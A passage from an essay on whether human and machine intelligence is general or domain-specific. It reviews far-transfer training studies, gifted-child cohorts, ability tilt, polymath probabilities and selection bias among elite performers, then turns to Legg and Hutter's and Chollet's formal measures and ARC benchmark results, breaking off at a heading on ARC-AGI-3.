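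Sala and Gobet ran an experiment of this kind with 233 children in 2017. One group had 25 hours of chess, another learned draughts, and a third did nothing special. The three groups did equally well on mathematical problems afterwards. Research on other kinds of training has followed the same course:

| Training | Average gain in weaker studies | With active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, on school and mental skills | 0.34 | No clear gain in mathematics |
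| Music, on school and mental skills | 0.20 | About 0 |
| Working memory, on non-verbal reasoning | About 0.2 | About 0.05 |

The music figures come from Sala and Gobet's 2020 review of 54 studies, and the weaker studies in that row also did not assign children at random. Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann dispute the result and think the same studies show a small benefit. The working-memory figures come from a 2016 review by Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme. They did find near transfer, since people who trained on one working-memory task usually improved on others. In 2019 Sala and colleagues combined earlier reviews of many kinds of training and concluded that far transfer is essentially zero after accounting for publication bias and the effects of expecting to improve.

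The result for working memory is the most surprising, because working memory correlates strongly with fluid reasoning. If better working memory caused better reasoning, training it should improve reasoning. Perhaps the training improves only the tricks people use on working-memory tests, as with the digit student, and not the underlying capacity.

In most of these studies, people trained for tens of hours, whereas experts practise for thousands. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to become chess masters, so they cannot rule out a general benefit that builds slowly over years of study. Schooling raises IQ, but schools teach many subjects directly and seem to improve particular abilities rather than g.

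### A savant pianist

A savant is someone with a severe mental disability, often autism, and one outstanding skill. In 1985 John Sloboda, Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor studied NP, an autistic savant in his early twenties who had an IQ of about 60 and hardly spoke. They played him a recording of an unfamiliar piano piece by Grieg. Within 12 minutes he could play all 64 bars from memory with only about 8% of the notes wrong. A professional pianist who tried the same task remembered far less.

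The researchers then tested them both on a short piece by Bartók that didn't follow the usual rules of harmony. NP got more than 60% of the notes wrong, and the professional did better. NP's memory seems to have worked like a chess master's. He could remember music built from familiar patterns but struggled without them.

NP had great depth in one domain and very little breadth, so exceptional skill doesn't always require high general intelligence. Most people could still have a general capacity, since a single case can't show what is typical. Savant skills are also concentrated in a few areas with regular patterns, such as music, drawing and working out which day of the week a date fell on, and there are no known savants in law or in running a company.

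### Learning a new skill

A finished skill is narrow because it consists largely of knowledge about one domain. The 50,000 patterns that a chess master knows don't help with learning French. But the ability to learn them may be general. Stern describes working memory as a general-purpose resource for learning, which lets people connect new information of any kind with what they already know. This fits Thorndike's finding that the pupils who began with the highest scores improved the most, whichever subjects they took.

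People differ in how much practice they need. Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found in 2007 that some chess players reached master level after about 3,000 hours of practice, while others needed more than 23,000. Starting age also seems to matter. Burgoyne and colleagues cite the same study's finding that players who started by the age of 12 had a 24% chance of reaching international level, compared with 2% for those who started later. Early specialisation may not be the reason, though, since many world-class performers tried several activities as children.

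Other evidence suggests that people learn at more similar speeds than they appear to. In 2023, Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million answers from students using online exercises in mathematics, science and languages. At the start, the stronger half of students got about 75% of questions right and the weaker half about 55%, but both halves improved at nearly the same rate, about 2.5 percentage points per attempt. The exercises gave good feedback on small, well-defined skills, and the stronger students may have learned more beforehand, from lectures or earlier courses, so the study doesn't show that everyone learns equally well in every setting.

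If that is right, it weakens the case that people differ greatly in learning ability, but not the case for a general ability to learn, since nearly everyone could have one to about the same degree.

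## What exceptional achievers show about breadth

Studies of ordinary learners can't show what produces genius. One common explanation is that a genius has unusually high general ability and happens to apply it to a field such as physics or music. The other is that a genius has somewhat high general ability, along with a talent for one field, great persistence and good timing.

Either explanation could account for how rare geniuses are. If IQ follows a bell curve, about one person in a million has an IQ above 171. Someone in the top 1% for each of three unrelated qualities is also one in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), but might have an IQ of only 135.

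If genius is mostly general ability, the children with the highest test scores should become the greatest achievers, and great achievers should have been able to excel in almost any field. If genius is a combination, many top scorers will achieve less than people with lower scores, and great achievers will have uneven strengths that suit their field.

### Terman's gifted children

In 1921 Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, began looking for California's brightest schoolchildren. He followed 1,528 of them, nearly all with IQs of at least 135, into adulthood. By middle age the roughly 800 men in the group had published 67 books and more than 1,400 academic and technical articles, and held about 150 patents.

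None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys whom Terman had tested and rejected did. William Shockley shared the 1956 physics prize for the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won the 1968 prize for his work on particles. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* adds that James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, and the physicist Richard Feynman had IQ scores too low for Mensa, which admits the top 2%. Feynman's score came from a school test, and he later finished in the top five in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for American students, so the test probably missed much of his ability.

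The two rejected laureates count less against Terman than they seem to, because so few people win Nobel Prizes. He chose 1,528 children from about 168,000, or 0.9%. If the children he chose were 20 times as likely as the average candidate to win a Nobel Prize, the chance of a given laureate being in his group would be 20 × 0.9%, or about 18%. The chance of Terman missing both would then be 0.82 × 0.82, or 67%. Even if his children were 50 times as likely to win, he would have missed both about 30% of the time.

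Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) simulated Terman's procedure, allowing for the unreliability of the tests, and reached a similar conclusion in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists*. The two rejections are therefore weak evidence about whether IQ helps people to win a Nobel Prize. They do count against the idea that genius always requires an extreme score, since probably thousands of other candidates scored as high as Shockley and Alvarez.

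In 1926 Terman's student Catharine Cox published estimates of the childhood IQs of 301 eminent people from history, based on biographies. The estimates correlated with eminence at only 0.25, or 0.16 after she allowed for the quality of the records. She concluded that high but not the highest intelligence, combined with the greatest persistence, achieves more than the highest intelligence with less persistence. Her estimates are shaky because biographers look for signs of early brilliance in people they already know became famous.

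Terman's own data supported the same conclusion. When he compared the most and least successful men in his group, their childhood IQs differed by only a few points, but the successful men were more persistent and confident. Everyone in the group had a very high IQ, though, so differences in IQ could have had little effect on who succeeded.

Terman's view fell between the two explanations. In 1954 he was convinced that great achievement in almost any field requires special talents "backed up by a lot of Spearman's g" (quoted in Lubinski and Benbow, 2021, *Intellectual Precocity*). He added that tests of g can't predict the direction that achievement will take.

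### Differences within the top 1%

Some psychologists concluded from Terman's results that extra ability stops mattering above a certain level, often put at an IQ of about 120. Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971. He suspected that a test of mathematical reasoning would have identified Shockley and Alvarez. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, Stanley planned to run the study for 50 years, and it has followed more than 5,000 people.

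Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university admissions test for students about five years older. The brightest children get nearly everything right on tests meant for their own age, so their scores bunch together at the top, but on the SAT they spread out. Lubinski and Benbow, who took over the study, say that more than a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1%.

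Researchers divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1%, into quarters by their combined mathematical and verbal scores. More than 25 years later, the top quarter were considerably more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the top 5%. Even the bottom quarter did much better than the general population. Similar differences remained among people with the same level of degree from universities of similar standing.

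This is good evidence against a threshold, but weaker evidence that general ability is the cause, because adding two scores doesn't isolate what they share. If mathematical ability led to patents and verbal ability led to books, the total would predict success even without a general factor.

The researchers also followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning by age 13. A separate programme at Duke University did the same with 259 people:

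| Achievement | Stanley's study | Duke | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% | Under 2% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% | About 1% |
| Permanent post at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% | – |

Very few of these impressive careers amount to genius, and that would be true even if test scores mattered enormously. About 4 million children are born in the United States each year, so about 400 of them are in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics. Roughly five Americans a year win a Nobel Prize in science. Even if every winner came from this top group, only about 1% of the group would win.

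Selecting people by both interests and ability predicts who will become eminent somewhat better than selecting by ability alone. Lubinski and Benbow describe a comparison between 677 people chosen by test scores at 13 and 605 graduate students at leading American science and engineering departments. By age 50, 12% of those chosen by test scores and 20% of the graduate students had become eminent in their careers. The graduate students had an advantage, because they were already about 25 and well into a scientific career when researchers recruited them.

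In a slightly larger group of these students, the most accomplished, those who became leaders, had rather narrow interests. They had been more interested in science than the others and less interested in other subjects, and had worked longer hours. They had also scored higher on self-confidence and dominance, which fits the view that genius is a combination.

### Ability tilt

Scores at 13 also predict which field people will succeed in. Park (2007), in *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences*, used the scores of 2,409 participants to calculate two numbers for each person:

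level = mathematical score + verbal score

tilt = mathematical score − verbal score

At the time, 13-year-olds who scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in verbal reasoning were in the top 1 in 10,000. Those who scored at least 500 in mathematics or 430 in verbal reasoning were in the top 1 in 200. Suppose one girl scores 700 in mathematics and 430 in verbal reasoning, while another scores 500 and 630. Both have a level of 1,130, so a single overall score would not distinguish them, even though their tilts are +270 and −130.

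Level predicted how much people achieved, and tilt predicted the kind of achievement. People with relatively high mathematical scores tended to produce scientific papers and patents, while those with relatively high verbal scores tended to produce books and other writing.

Spatial ability helps predict what kind of work people produce, even after accounting for mathematical and verbal ability. Researchers gave spatial tests to 563 participants in the late 1970s. By age 48, 160 of them had published academic work or obtained a patent. Mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.5% of the variance in which kind of work they had produced, and adding spatial ability raised this to 18%. People with patents had been stronger in spatial than in verbal ability, while people who published in the humanities and social sciences had been stronger in verbal ability. Those who published in the physical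 sciences, mathematics or engineering tended to be strong in all three.

Thirty-five years is a long time for a test to keep any predictive power, but at 18%, most of the choice of field still depends on other things, such as interests and opportunities. Tilt could also influence the choice through preference. A girl who is excellent at writing and very good at mathematics may enjoy writing more, even though she could have succeeded as an engineer.

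We should expect large tilts among people selected for one extreme score, whether or not they have a lot of general ability. Some participants in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics had verbal scores only around the top 1% cut-off. The correlation between two abilities determines how common such gaps should be.

### Being exceptional in two subjects

Suppose that skills in two domains correlate at 0.5, and that someone is 4 standard deviations above average in one of them. About 1 person in 31,600 does that well. If scores follow a bell curve, the best prediction for the other domain is the first score multiplied by the correlation:

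0.5 × 4 = 2 standard deviations above average

That is better than about 98% of people, so the prediction is for a very able person but not another one-in-31,600 talent. Actual scores will vary around the prediction, with a standard deviation of:

√(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87

To reach 4 standard deviations in the second domain as well, the person has to beat the prediction by 2, which is 2 / 0.87 = 2.3 of these smaller units. The chance of that is about 1%. This sounds tiny, but it is roughly 330 times the chance for a randomly chosen person. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

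| Correlation between domains | Expected standing in the second domain | Chance of also exceeding 4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average | 0.003% |
| 0.3 | Above 88% of people | 0.17% |
| 0.5 | Above 98% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | Above 99.7% | 4.6% |

We can also estimate the number of polymaths, people who are exceptional in more than one domain. In a world of 8 billion people, about 250,000 are more than 4 standard deviations above the mean in a given domain. If a second domain were unrelated to the first, only about 8 people would reach that level in both. If the correlation were 0.5, about 4,000 would. A general factor that produced this correlation would make polymaths hundreds of times more common than if the domains were unrelated, but more than 98% of the top performers in one domain would still fall short of that level in the other.

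The opposite case is just as rare. If ability in two domains correlates at 0.5, only about 1% of people who are 4 standard deviations above average in one will be below average in the other. A chess champion who is ordinary at everything else would then be unusual. But chess skill and fluid reasoning correlate at only about 0.24, so about one champion in six would be below average in fluid reasoning.

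The same calculation partly supports both explanations of genius. If a correlation of 0.5 comes entirely from a general factor, and both domains depend on it equally, each domain has a loading of about 0.71 on that factor. Someone 4 standard deviations above the mean in one domain will then, on average, be 2.8 above it on the general factor, or an IQ of 142, and also 2.8 above it on whatever is specific to that domain, which could include talent, practice and luck. About 1 person in 430 has an IQ that high. On these assumptions, an exceptional performer has a lot of general ability, but far less than one would expect from the performance alone.

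This assumes that the two sets of scores follow bell curves together, and that the correlation is the same at the top as in the middle. Nobody has tested this properly at 4 standard deviations above the mean, because few tests measure that high and few people score there. The figures also apply to skill more than to achievement or fame, because a few people produce most papers, patents and compositions, so counts of these don't follow a bell curve.

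### Whether correlations weaken at high ability

Spearman himself doubted that the correlation between tests was constant. In 1927 he compared 12 tests in two groups of children and found an average correlation of 0.47 in the ordinary group and 0.78 in a group of 22 children with intellectual disabilities. He called this the law of diminishing returns, because extra general ability seemed to bring less and less benefit. In 1989 Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found that correlations among the parts of a standard IQ test were about twice as high in the least able group as in the most able.

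If Spearman was right, the table above overstates how likely polymaths are. A drop in the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3 would make matching an exceptional score in a second domain about a sixth as likely. The lower correlation would also support the view that genius is a combination, since differences between very able people would depend more on their specific strengths. Process overlap theory also predicts the law.

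But several artefacts could produce the same pattern. If a test is too easy, able people all score near the maximum, and their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. In 1995, Gerard Fogarty and Lazar Stankov found that the law could fail when the tasks were hard enough for able people. Aja Murray, Henry Dixon and Wendy Johnson showed in 2013 that lopsided score distributions can also create an apparent decline or hide a real one.

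Dividing people by their test scores also restricts the range of ability within each group, so a fair comparison needs high and low groups with equally wide ranges. When Diego Blum and Heinz Holling combined the available studies in 2017, they still found lower correlations at higher ability, so the law probably holds to some extent. But most of this research covers the ordinary range of ability and provides little evidence about people as exceptional as Nobel laureates.

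### The early years of top performers

Researchers can also study genius by looking back at what top performers did when they were young. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) combined 19 datasets covering 34,839 top performers, including Olympic athletes, chess players, opera composers and Nobel laureates.

They found that young stars and adult stars are mostly different people. In sport, 82% of junior internationals never competed internationally as adults, and 72% of adult internationals had not done so as juniors. For every 100 junior internationals, 18 also compete internationally as adults. Those 18 make up 28% of all adult internationals, who therefore number about 64. The two groups together contain about 146 people, and 12% of them belong to both.

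Early success is still a good sign. Güllich and colleagues report that the odds of reaching the top as an adult are about 49 times as high for junior internationals as for other athletes. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 young athletes compete internationally, and 180 of them do so again as adults. If the other 99,000 have one forty-ninth of those odds, about 440 of them will still become adult internationals, because the group is so large.

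One of their comparisons is misleading. They say that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for salary are 99% different people, but the second group is five times as large. Even if every child in the top 1% grew up to be in the top 5% of earners, 80% of the people in either group would belong to only one.

Güllich and colleagues also compared the very best performers with people just below them, and found that the best had usually made slower progress early on. The early-career work of Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry was cited less than that of nominees who never won. In a comparison of only 24 chess players, those ranked in the world's top three were 48 Elo points stronger at their peak than those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points weaker at age 14.

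The best performers had also started out more broadly. On average, world-class athletes had practised two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. A typical world-class athlete had done more practice in other sports than about 70% of national-class athletes. The difference was similar for scientists, measured by their experience of other disciplines and professions, and slightly smaller for composers. Across 911 operas by 59 composers, an opera tended to be more successful if its composer had already written more works in a variety of genres, and less successful if he had written many operas of the same type.

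Güllich and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the link with early breadth. Trying several fields may help people find the one that suits them best, make them better learners, or protect them from injury and burnout. Only better learning would involve anything like a general ability, and it would require far transfer, which experiments on chess, music and memory training have mostly failed to find. Finding the right field requires no transfer. If this explains the link, it would suggest that people's talents are quite specific, because someone with enough general ability wouldn't need to search.

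### Selection and the negative link with early success

Critics say the negative link between early and adult performance could come from studying only elite performers. *Selektions bias* (2025), a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, quotes the researcher Michel Nivard, who argues that the two are positively related in the whole population and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship.

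Whether this can happen depends on how people enter the elite group. If early and adult performance correlate at 0.5 among everyone in a field, studying only the top 1% by adult performance narrows the range and lowers the correlation to about 0.18, but it remains positive.

Suppose early success also helps people enter the elite group, because it brings scholarships, good coaches and a reputation. If the group is the top 1% by the sum of early and adult performance, the correlation between the two within the group is about −0.55. It is negative because early stars can enter with a less impressive adult record, much as bright children could enter England's elite chess group with less practice.

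Güllich and colleagues reply to two statistical objections, saying that neither a narrow range of performance nor the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones would make the link negative. The figure of 0.18 shows that they are right about the narrow range, but their reply doesn't cover selection that depends partly on early success.

This kind of selection seems likely among Nobel nominees, since scientists need a reputation to be nominated and an early discovery helps build one. It is less obvious among athletes, whom the researchers grouped by their adult results, but early success could still affect who is competing as an adult. Young stars who stop improving may keep competing at national level because they have funding and a coach, while equally good athletes without early success give up.

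*Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports the critics with simulations and records of chess players and athletes over time. The results depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite. Selection can also make helpful and harmful influences look alike.

It is fairly clear that many top performers were not child stars, but much less clear that early success or early specialisation held anyone back. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* similarly warns parents and coaches that a negative correlation within an elite group can't show that early success is harmful. The same caution applies to the evidence for the benefits of early breadth, which also comes from comparing elite performers with one another.

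### Laureates' hobbies

Many Nobel laureates seem to have kept up broad interests as adults. Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein (2022), in *Polymathy Among Nobel Laureates as a Creative Strategy*, searched biographies and other records for all 773 people who won a prize between 1901 and 2008. They counted lasting interests in seven areas: crafts, performing arts, artistic writing, humanities and social sciences, sciences, nature activities and sports. In physics and in medicine, laureates with interests in two or more areas outnumbered those with only one by two to one. In economics, the ratio was nineteen to one.

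Some of these interests clearly helped. Dorothy Hodgkin, who won the chemistry prize in 1964, learned as a child to draw the finds at her parents' archaeological digs. She later worked out the structures of penicillin and insulin from X-ray patterns, which requires a good eye for three-dimensional shapes. Fridtjof Nansen won the Norwegian cross-country skiing championship twelve times and relied on his skiing as a polar explorer. He later won the peace prize for his work with refugees.

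The counts of laureates' hobbies are less convincing than the individual stories, because biographers record the hobbies of Nobel laureates in far more detail than those of ordinary chemists, which makes laureates appear to have more of them. For about a fifth of the science laureates, the researchers found no evidence either way. Wealth and education could also explain part of the pattern. The Root-Bernsteins say that laureates had better access to education than most people, and a well-off family can pay for both a laboratory career and piano lessons.

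The standard for counting as a polymath is also low. A physicist who plays the violin and climbs mountains can qualify while being quite ordinary at both. If exceptional scientists average 2 standard deviations above the mean in other domains, as in the earlier calculation, we should expect many of them to be good amateur musicians or writers and very few to be great ones.

### The burden of knowledge

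Galton thought that nobody at Cambridge came first in both mathematics and classics any more because each subject now took too much time. In 2009 Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, made a similar argument about science and technology, which he called the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything new. They can respond by spending longer in education, specialising in a smaller area, or working in teams with people who know other things.

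Jones found all three responses in American patent records. The average age at a first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, inventors became less likely to switch fields, and teams grew by about 17% per decade.

If it takes five years to reach the frontier of a field, someone who starts at 20 can reach the frontiers of three fields by 35. If it takes ten years, the same person can reach only one by that age. Their breadth at the highest level falls by two-thirds even though their general ability is the same.

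In a more recent study, *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues analysed the publications of some 2.3 million scholars. They sorted papers into 292 fields, such as organic chemistry and molecular biology, and classed scholars as specialists if at least half of their papers were in one field, and as generalists otherwise. The share of generalists fell from about 49% in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s.

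Among scholars with enough papers to track over time, 77% stayed either broad or narrow throughout their careers. Risha and colleagues conclude that breadth is a fairly stable personal trait. But breadth might equally depend on people's jobs, since a chemist who works in a hospital may have to publish in several fields whatever her temperament.

All-generalist teams were 31% more likely than teams of specialists to produce highly disruptive papers, meaning papers that later researchers cite without citing the earlier work those papers built on. The comparison controlled for team size, year and average career length, but not for ability. If abler scientists are more likely to work in several fields, their ability could explain part of the advantage. Someone who works in organic chemistry, biochemistry and pharmacology can also qualify as a generalist by this measure, but that is much less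 breadth than Galton's students showed by coming top in both mathematics and Greek.

### Simultaneous discovery

If genius depends partly on timing, different people should often make the same discovery at about the same time, once the necessary knowledge is available. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876.

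These cases show that many famous discoveries didn't depend on one irreplaceable person, but not that anyone could have made them. Leibniz was also a philosopher, lawyer, historian and diplomat, and is one of history's best examples of a polymath. Lists of simultaneous discoveries leave out discoveries that only one person made, so we can't use them to estimate how often a genius was replaceable.

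The number of people involved in simultaneous discoveries suggests that chance plays a large role. The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 such discoveries, and 179 of them involved only two people. If discoveries were inevitable once the time was right, many more would involve five or ten. The historian of science Derek Price found that the pattern resembled what we would see if the number of discoverers varied randomly around an average of one. About 37% of discoveries would then have one discoverer, 26% would have two or more, and 37% would have none and go unmade for the time being.

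Merton thought genius was compatible with simultaneous discovery. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 simultaneous discoveries, which he shared with some 30 other scientists, many of them famous. Each discovery would probably have happened without Kelvin, but it would have taken many able people to replace him. On this view, a genius is someone who does the work of many good scientists, which requires unusual ability even if each discovery also depends on timing.

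### Von Neumann and Ramanujan

John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born mathematician, is perhaps the best evidence that genius is a large amount of general ability. He put quantum mechanics on a rigorous mathematical footing, helped to found game theory, and wrote an early description of the design that most computers still use. He also worked on set theory, the atomic bomb and weather forecasting. Outstanding colleagues said that he thought faster than anyone else they had met.

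His achievements are less varied than the list suggests, since he entered nearly all of these fields by finding a mathematical structure in them. One extraordinary mathematical talent, applied to many subjects, could explain most of them. He also knew a lot outside mathematics, especially about history, but he didn't produce great work in history or the arts.

Timing also affected what von Neumann got credit for. In 1930 Kurt Gödel announced that any consistent system of arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Within weeks von Neumann worked out that such a system can't prove its own consistency, and he wrote to Gödel, who had already sent the same result for publication.

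Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) looks like the opposite case. He grew up in southern India and learned much of his mathematics from a book that listed thousands of results with hardly any proofs. He lost his college scholarship because he neglected every other subject, and left without a degree. In 1913 he sent about 120 results to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who recognised some as known, could prove others only with difficulty, and found a few unlike anything he had seen. Cambridge gave Ramanujan a degree for his research in 1916, and two years later he became a Fellow of the Royal Society.

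Ramanujan had great depth in mathematics, and his academic record showed very little breadth. He failed exams in other subjects because he didn't study them, so the failures don't tell us whether he could have learned them. Hardy remembered him as good company and as someone who enjoyed talking about politics as well as mathematics. Nobody gave Ramanujan an intelligence test, and his case fits equally well with a single large capacity that he devoted to one subject and with an extreme talent for mathematics alone.

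Writers usually choose such examples because they already favour one explanation, and someone who favours the opposite one can choose the other man. Both also became famous partly through luck. Ramanujan had written to other British mathematicians before Hardy without success, and if Hardy had thrown the letter away too, we might never have heard of him. We can't count the people of similar talent whose letters went unanswered.

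## General intelligence defined as the ability to learn

Ramanujan's exam results showed what he had studied, not what he could have learned. Test results are an even worse guide to a machine's ability to learn, because a company can give a machine almost any single skill by programming it in or by training on enough examples. Some AI researchers therefore define general intelligence by how well a system handles tasks it has not prepared for. Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence in much the same way, but the AI researchers have also tried to write the idea as a formula.

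### Legg and Hutter's measure

The computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter surveyed existing definitions of intelligence and concluded that most of them come down to achieving goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they expressed this as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a computer program, and μ is an environment, which could be anything from guessing coin tosses to running a factory. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of complexity.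 The agent's intelligence, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the sum (Σ) of the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate.

Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. There are infinitely many environments, so no agent could have a prepared answer for each, and an agent that does well in a great many of them has to learn as it goes. But the formula counts only reward, so reward earned through built-in knowledge counts as much as reward earned through learning.

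Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist gets full marks in the simplest one and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets 0.6 in all three:

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 bits | 0.031 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10 bits | 0.001 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Υ** | | **0.25** | **0.17** |

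The specialist scores higher, and the generalist would need to score about 0.89 in every environment to match it. If the specialist had mastered the 10-bit environment instead, it would score only 0.001.

A generalist does better when there are many complicated environments. Suppose there is one environment of 2 bits, 8 of 5 bits and 256 of 10 bits. Each group now has a total weight of 0.25. The specialist still scores 0.25, but the generalist scores 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. So a generalist outscores a specialist only when enough weight falls on the environments that the specialist can't handle.

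Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. It is hard to see why a doctor's skill should count for less because medicine is complicated. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, though, because infinitely many environments with equal weights would add up to an infinite total.

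### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a program that simulates chess might need only a few bits. Legg and Hutter must therefore choose a reference machine, an idealised computer on which they measure the length of every program.

Any such computer can imitate any other by running a translation program. If that program is 10 bits long, switching machines can raise an environment's complexity by up to 10 bits and so cut its weight by a factor of up to 1,024. If another machine swapped the complexities of the simplest and most complicated environments in the three-environment example, the specialist's score would fall from 0.25 to 0.001 and the generalist's would stay at 0.17, even though neither had changed.

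*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, 2015) shows how severe this problem can be. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, weights every possible environment by its simplicity, rules out those that conflict with what it has observed, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No agent gets a higher Υ than AIXI when Υ is defined with AIXI's own reference machine. But Leike and Hutter constructed reference machines on which AIXI assigns a high probability to an environment where any departure from a fixed routine ends all reward forever. If the routine is to do nothing, AIXI does nothing and never finds out that it isn't in that environment. They also proved that any agent a computer can run, however foolish, comes close to the maximum Υ on some reference machine.

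These machines are contrived, and a defender of the measure could insist on a simple one. But nobody has found a principle that determines which machine is right, so Υ is not a single objective number. It would still be informative if one agent scored higher than another on every reference machine that anyone considered reasonable.

The measure is also hard to use because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, replaced the infinite sum with a sample. They generated random programs in a very small programming language, used them as environments, and averaged the rewards that each of several learning programs earned. The estimates broadly favoured the more sophisticated learning programs, as one would hope, but they covered only environments written in that language.

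### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, thinks intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by its total reward. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes intelligence from skill, which is how well a system does a task. Developers with enough data or programmers can give a system skill. IBM's engineers, for example, supplied most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge.

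If we leave out the weights that Chollet gives to different tasks, a system that reaches a set standard on a task scores:

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the relevant information the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what that experience covered. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as an average over a stated scope of tasks.

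Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new board game, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. The first started with 0.1 units of relevant knowledge and needed 0.4 units of experience, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second started with 0.5 units and needed 2, so it scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 2) = 0.2. On this task, the first is five times as intelligent. Likewise, the chess players who reach master level after the least practice learn almost eight times as efficiently as those who need the most, if they all start with the same knowledge.

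Chollet also measures knowledge and experience by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate his formula exactly either. We can't even make a rough estimate for today's language models, because they have trained on a large part of everything people have written and we can't tell how much of it is relevant to a given puzzle.

Intelligence may also involve more than the ability to learn. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Chollet's definition is close to fluid reasoning and leaves out acquired knowledge. A doctor who learns slowly but has forty years of experience may handle a strange case better than a quick student. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Chollet's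 definition also leaves open whether a system has to choose its own goals or only has to do well at tasks that people give it.

Efficient learning in many domains doesn't require a single capacity. Chollet's formula averages over tasks, so a system with one method for learning languages, another for games and a third for mathematics could score as well as a system that learned all three the same way.

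### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published his paper with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle consists of coloured grids no larger than 30 by 30 squares. The solver sees some pairs of grids, usually two to six, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. Every puzzle has a different rule, such as deleting everything except the largest shape or letting the shapes fall to the bottom. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce the matching one.

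According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an annual competition to solve the puzzles, they rely only on "core knowledge" that children usually have before the age of four, such as the idea that a shape is one object. Solving them therefore requires no French or algebra. If everyone starts with the same relevant knowledge, differences in scores should mostly reflect how well people learn from the examples. This reasoning doesn't apply to machines, which may know much less than a four-year-old about objects but have seen millions more grids.

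Scores on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, rose sharply once language models could work through a problem at length before answering. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles in December 2024, at about $27 per puzzle. In 2025, ARC Prize released harder puzzles in the same format, called ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of them.

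*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. This supports Chollet's view that skill and efficiency are separate.

A system can also do well on ARC-AGI-1 without any breadth. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model that the company trained only on ARC puzzles, in a little over four hours on one chip. Cognizant says the model solved about 76% of the published evaluation puzzles, but it can't write a sentence or add numbers. It scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so what it learned doesn't carry over well even to harder puzzles of the same kind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, and Cognizant's result, if it holds up, is a clear example.

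### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

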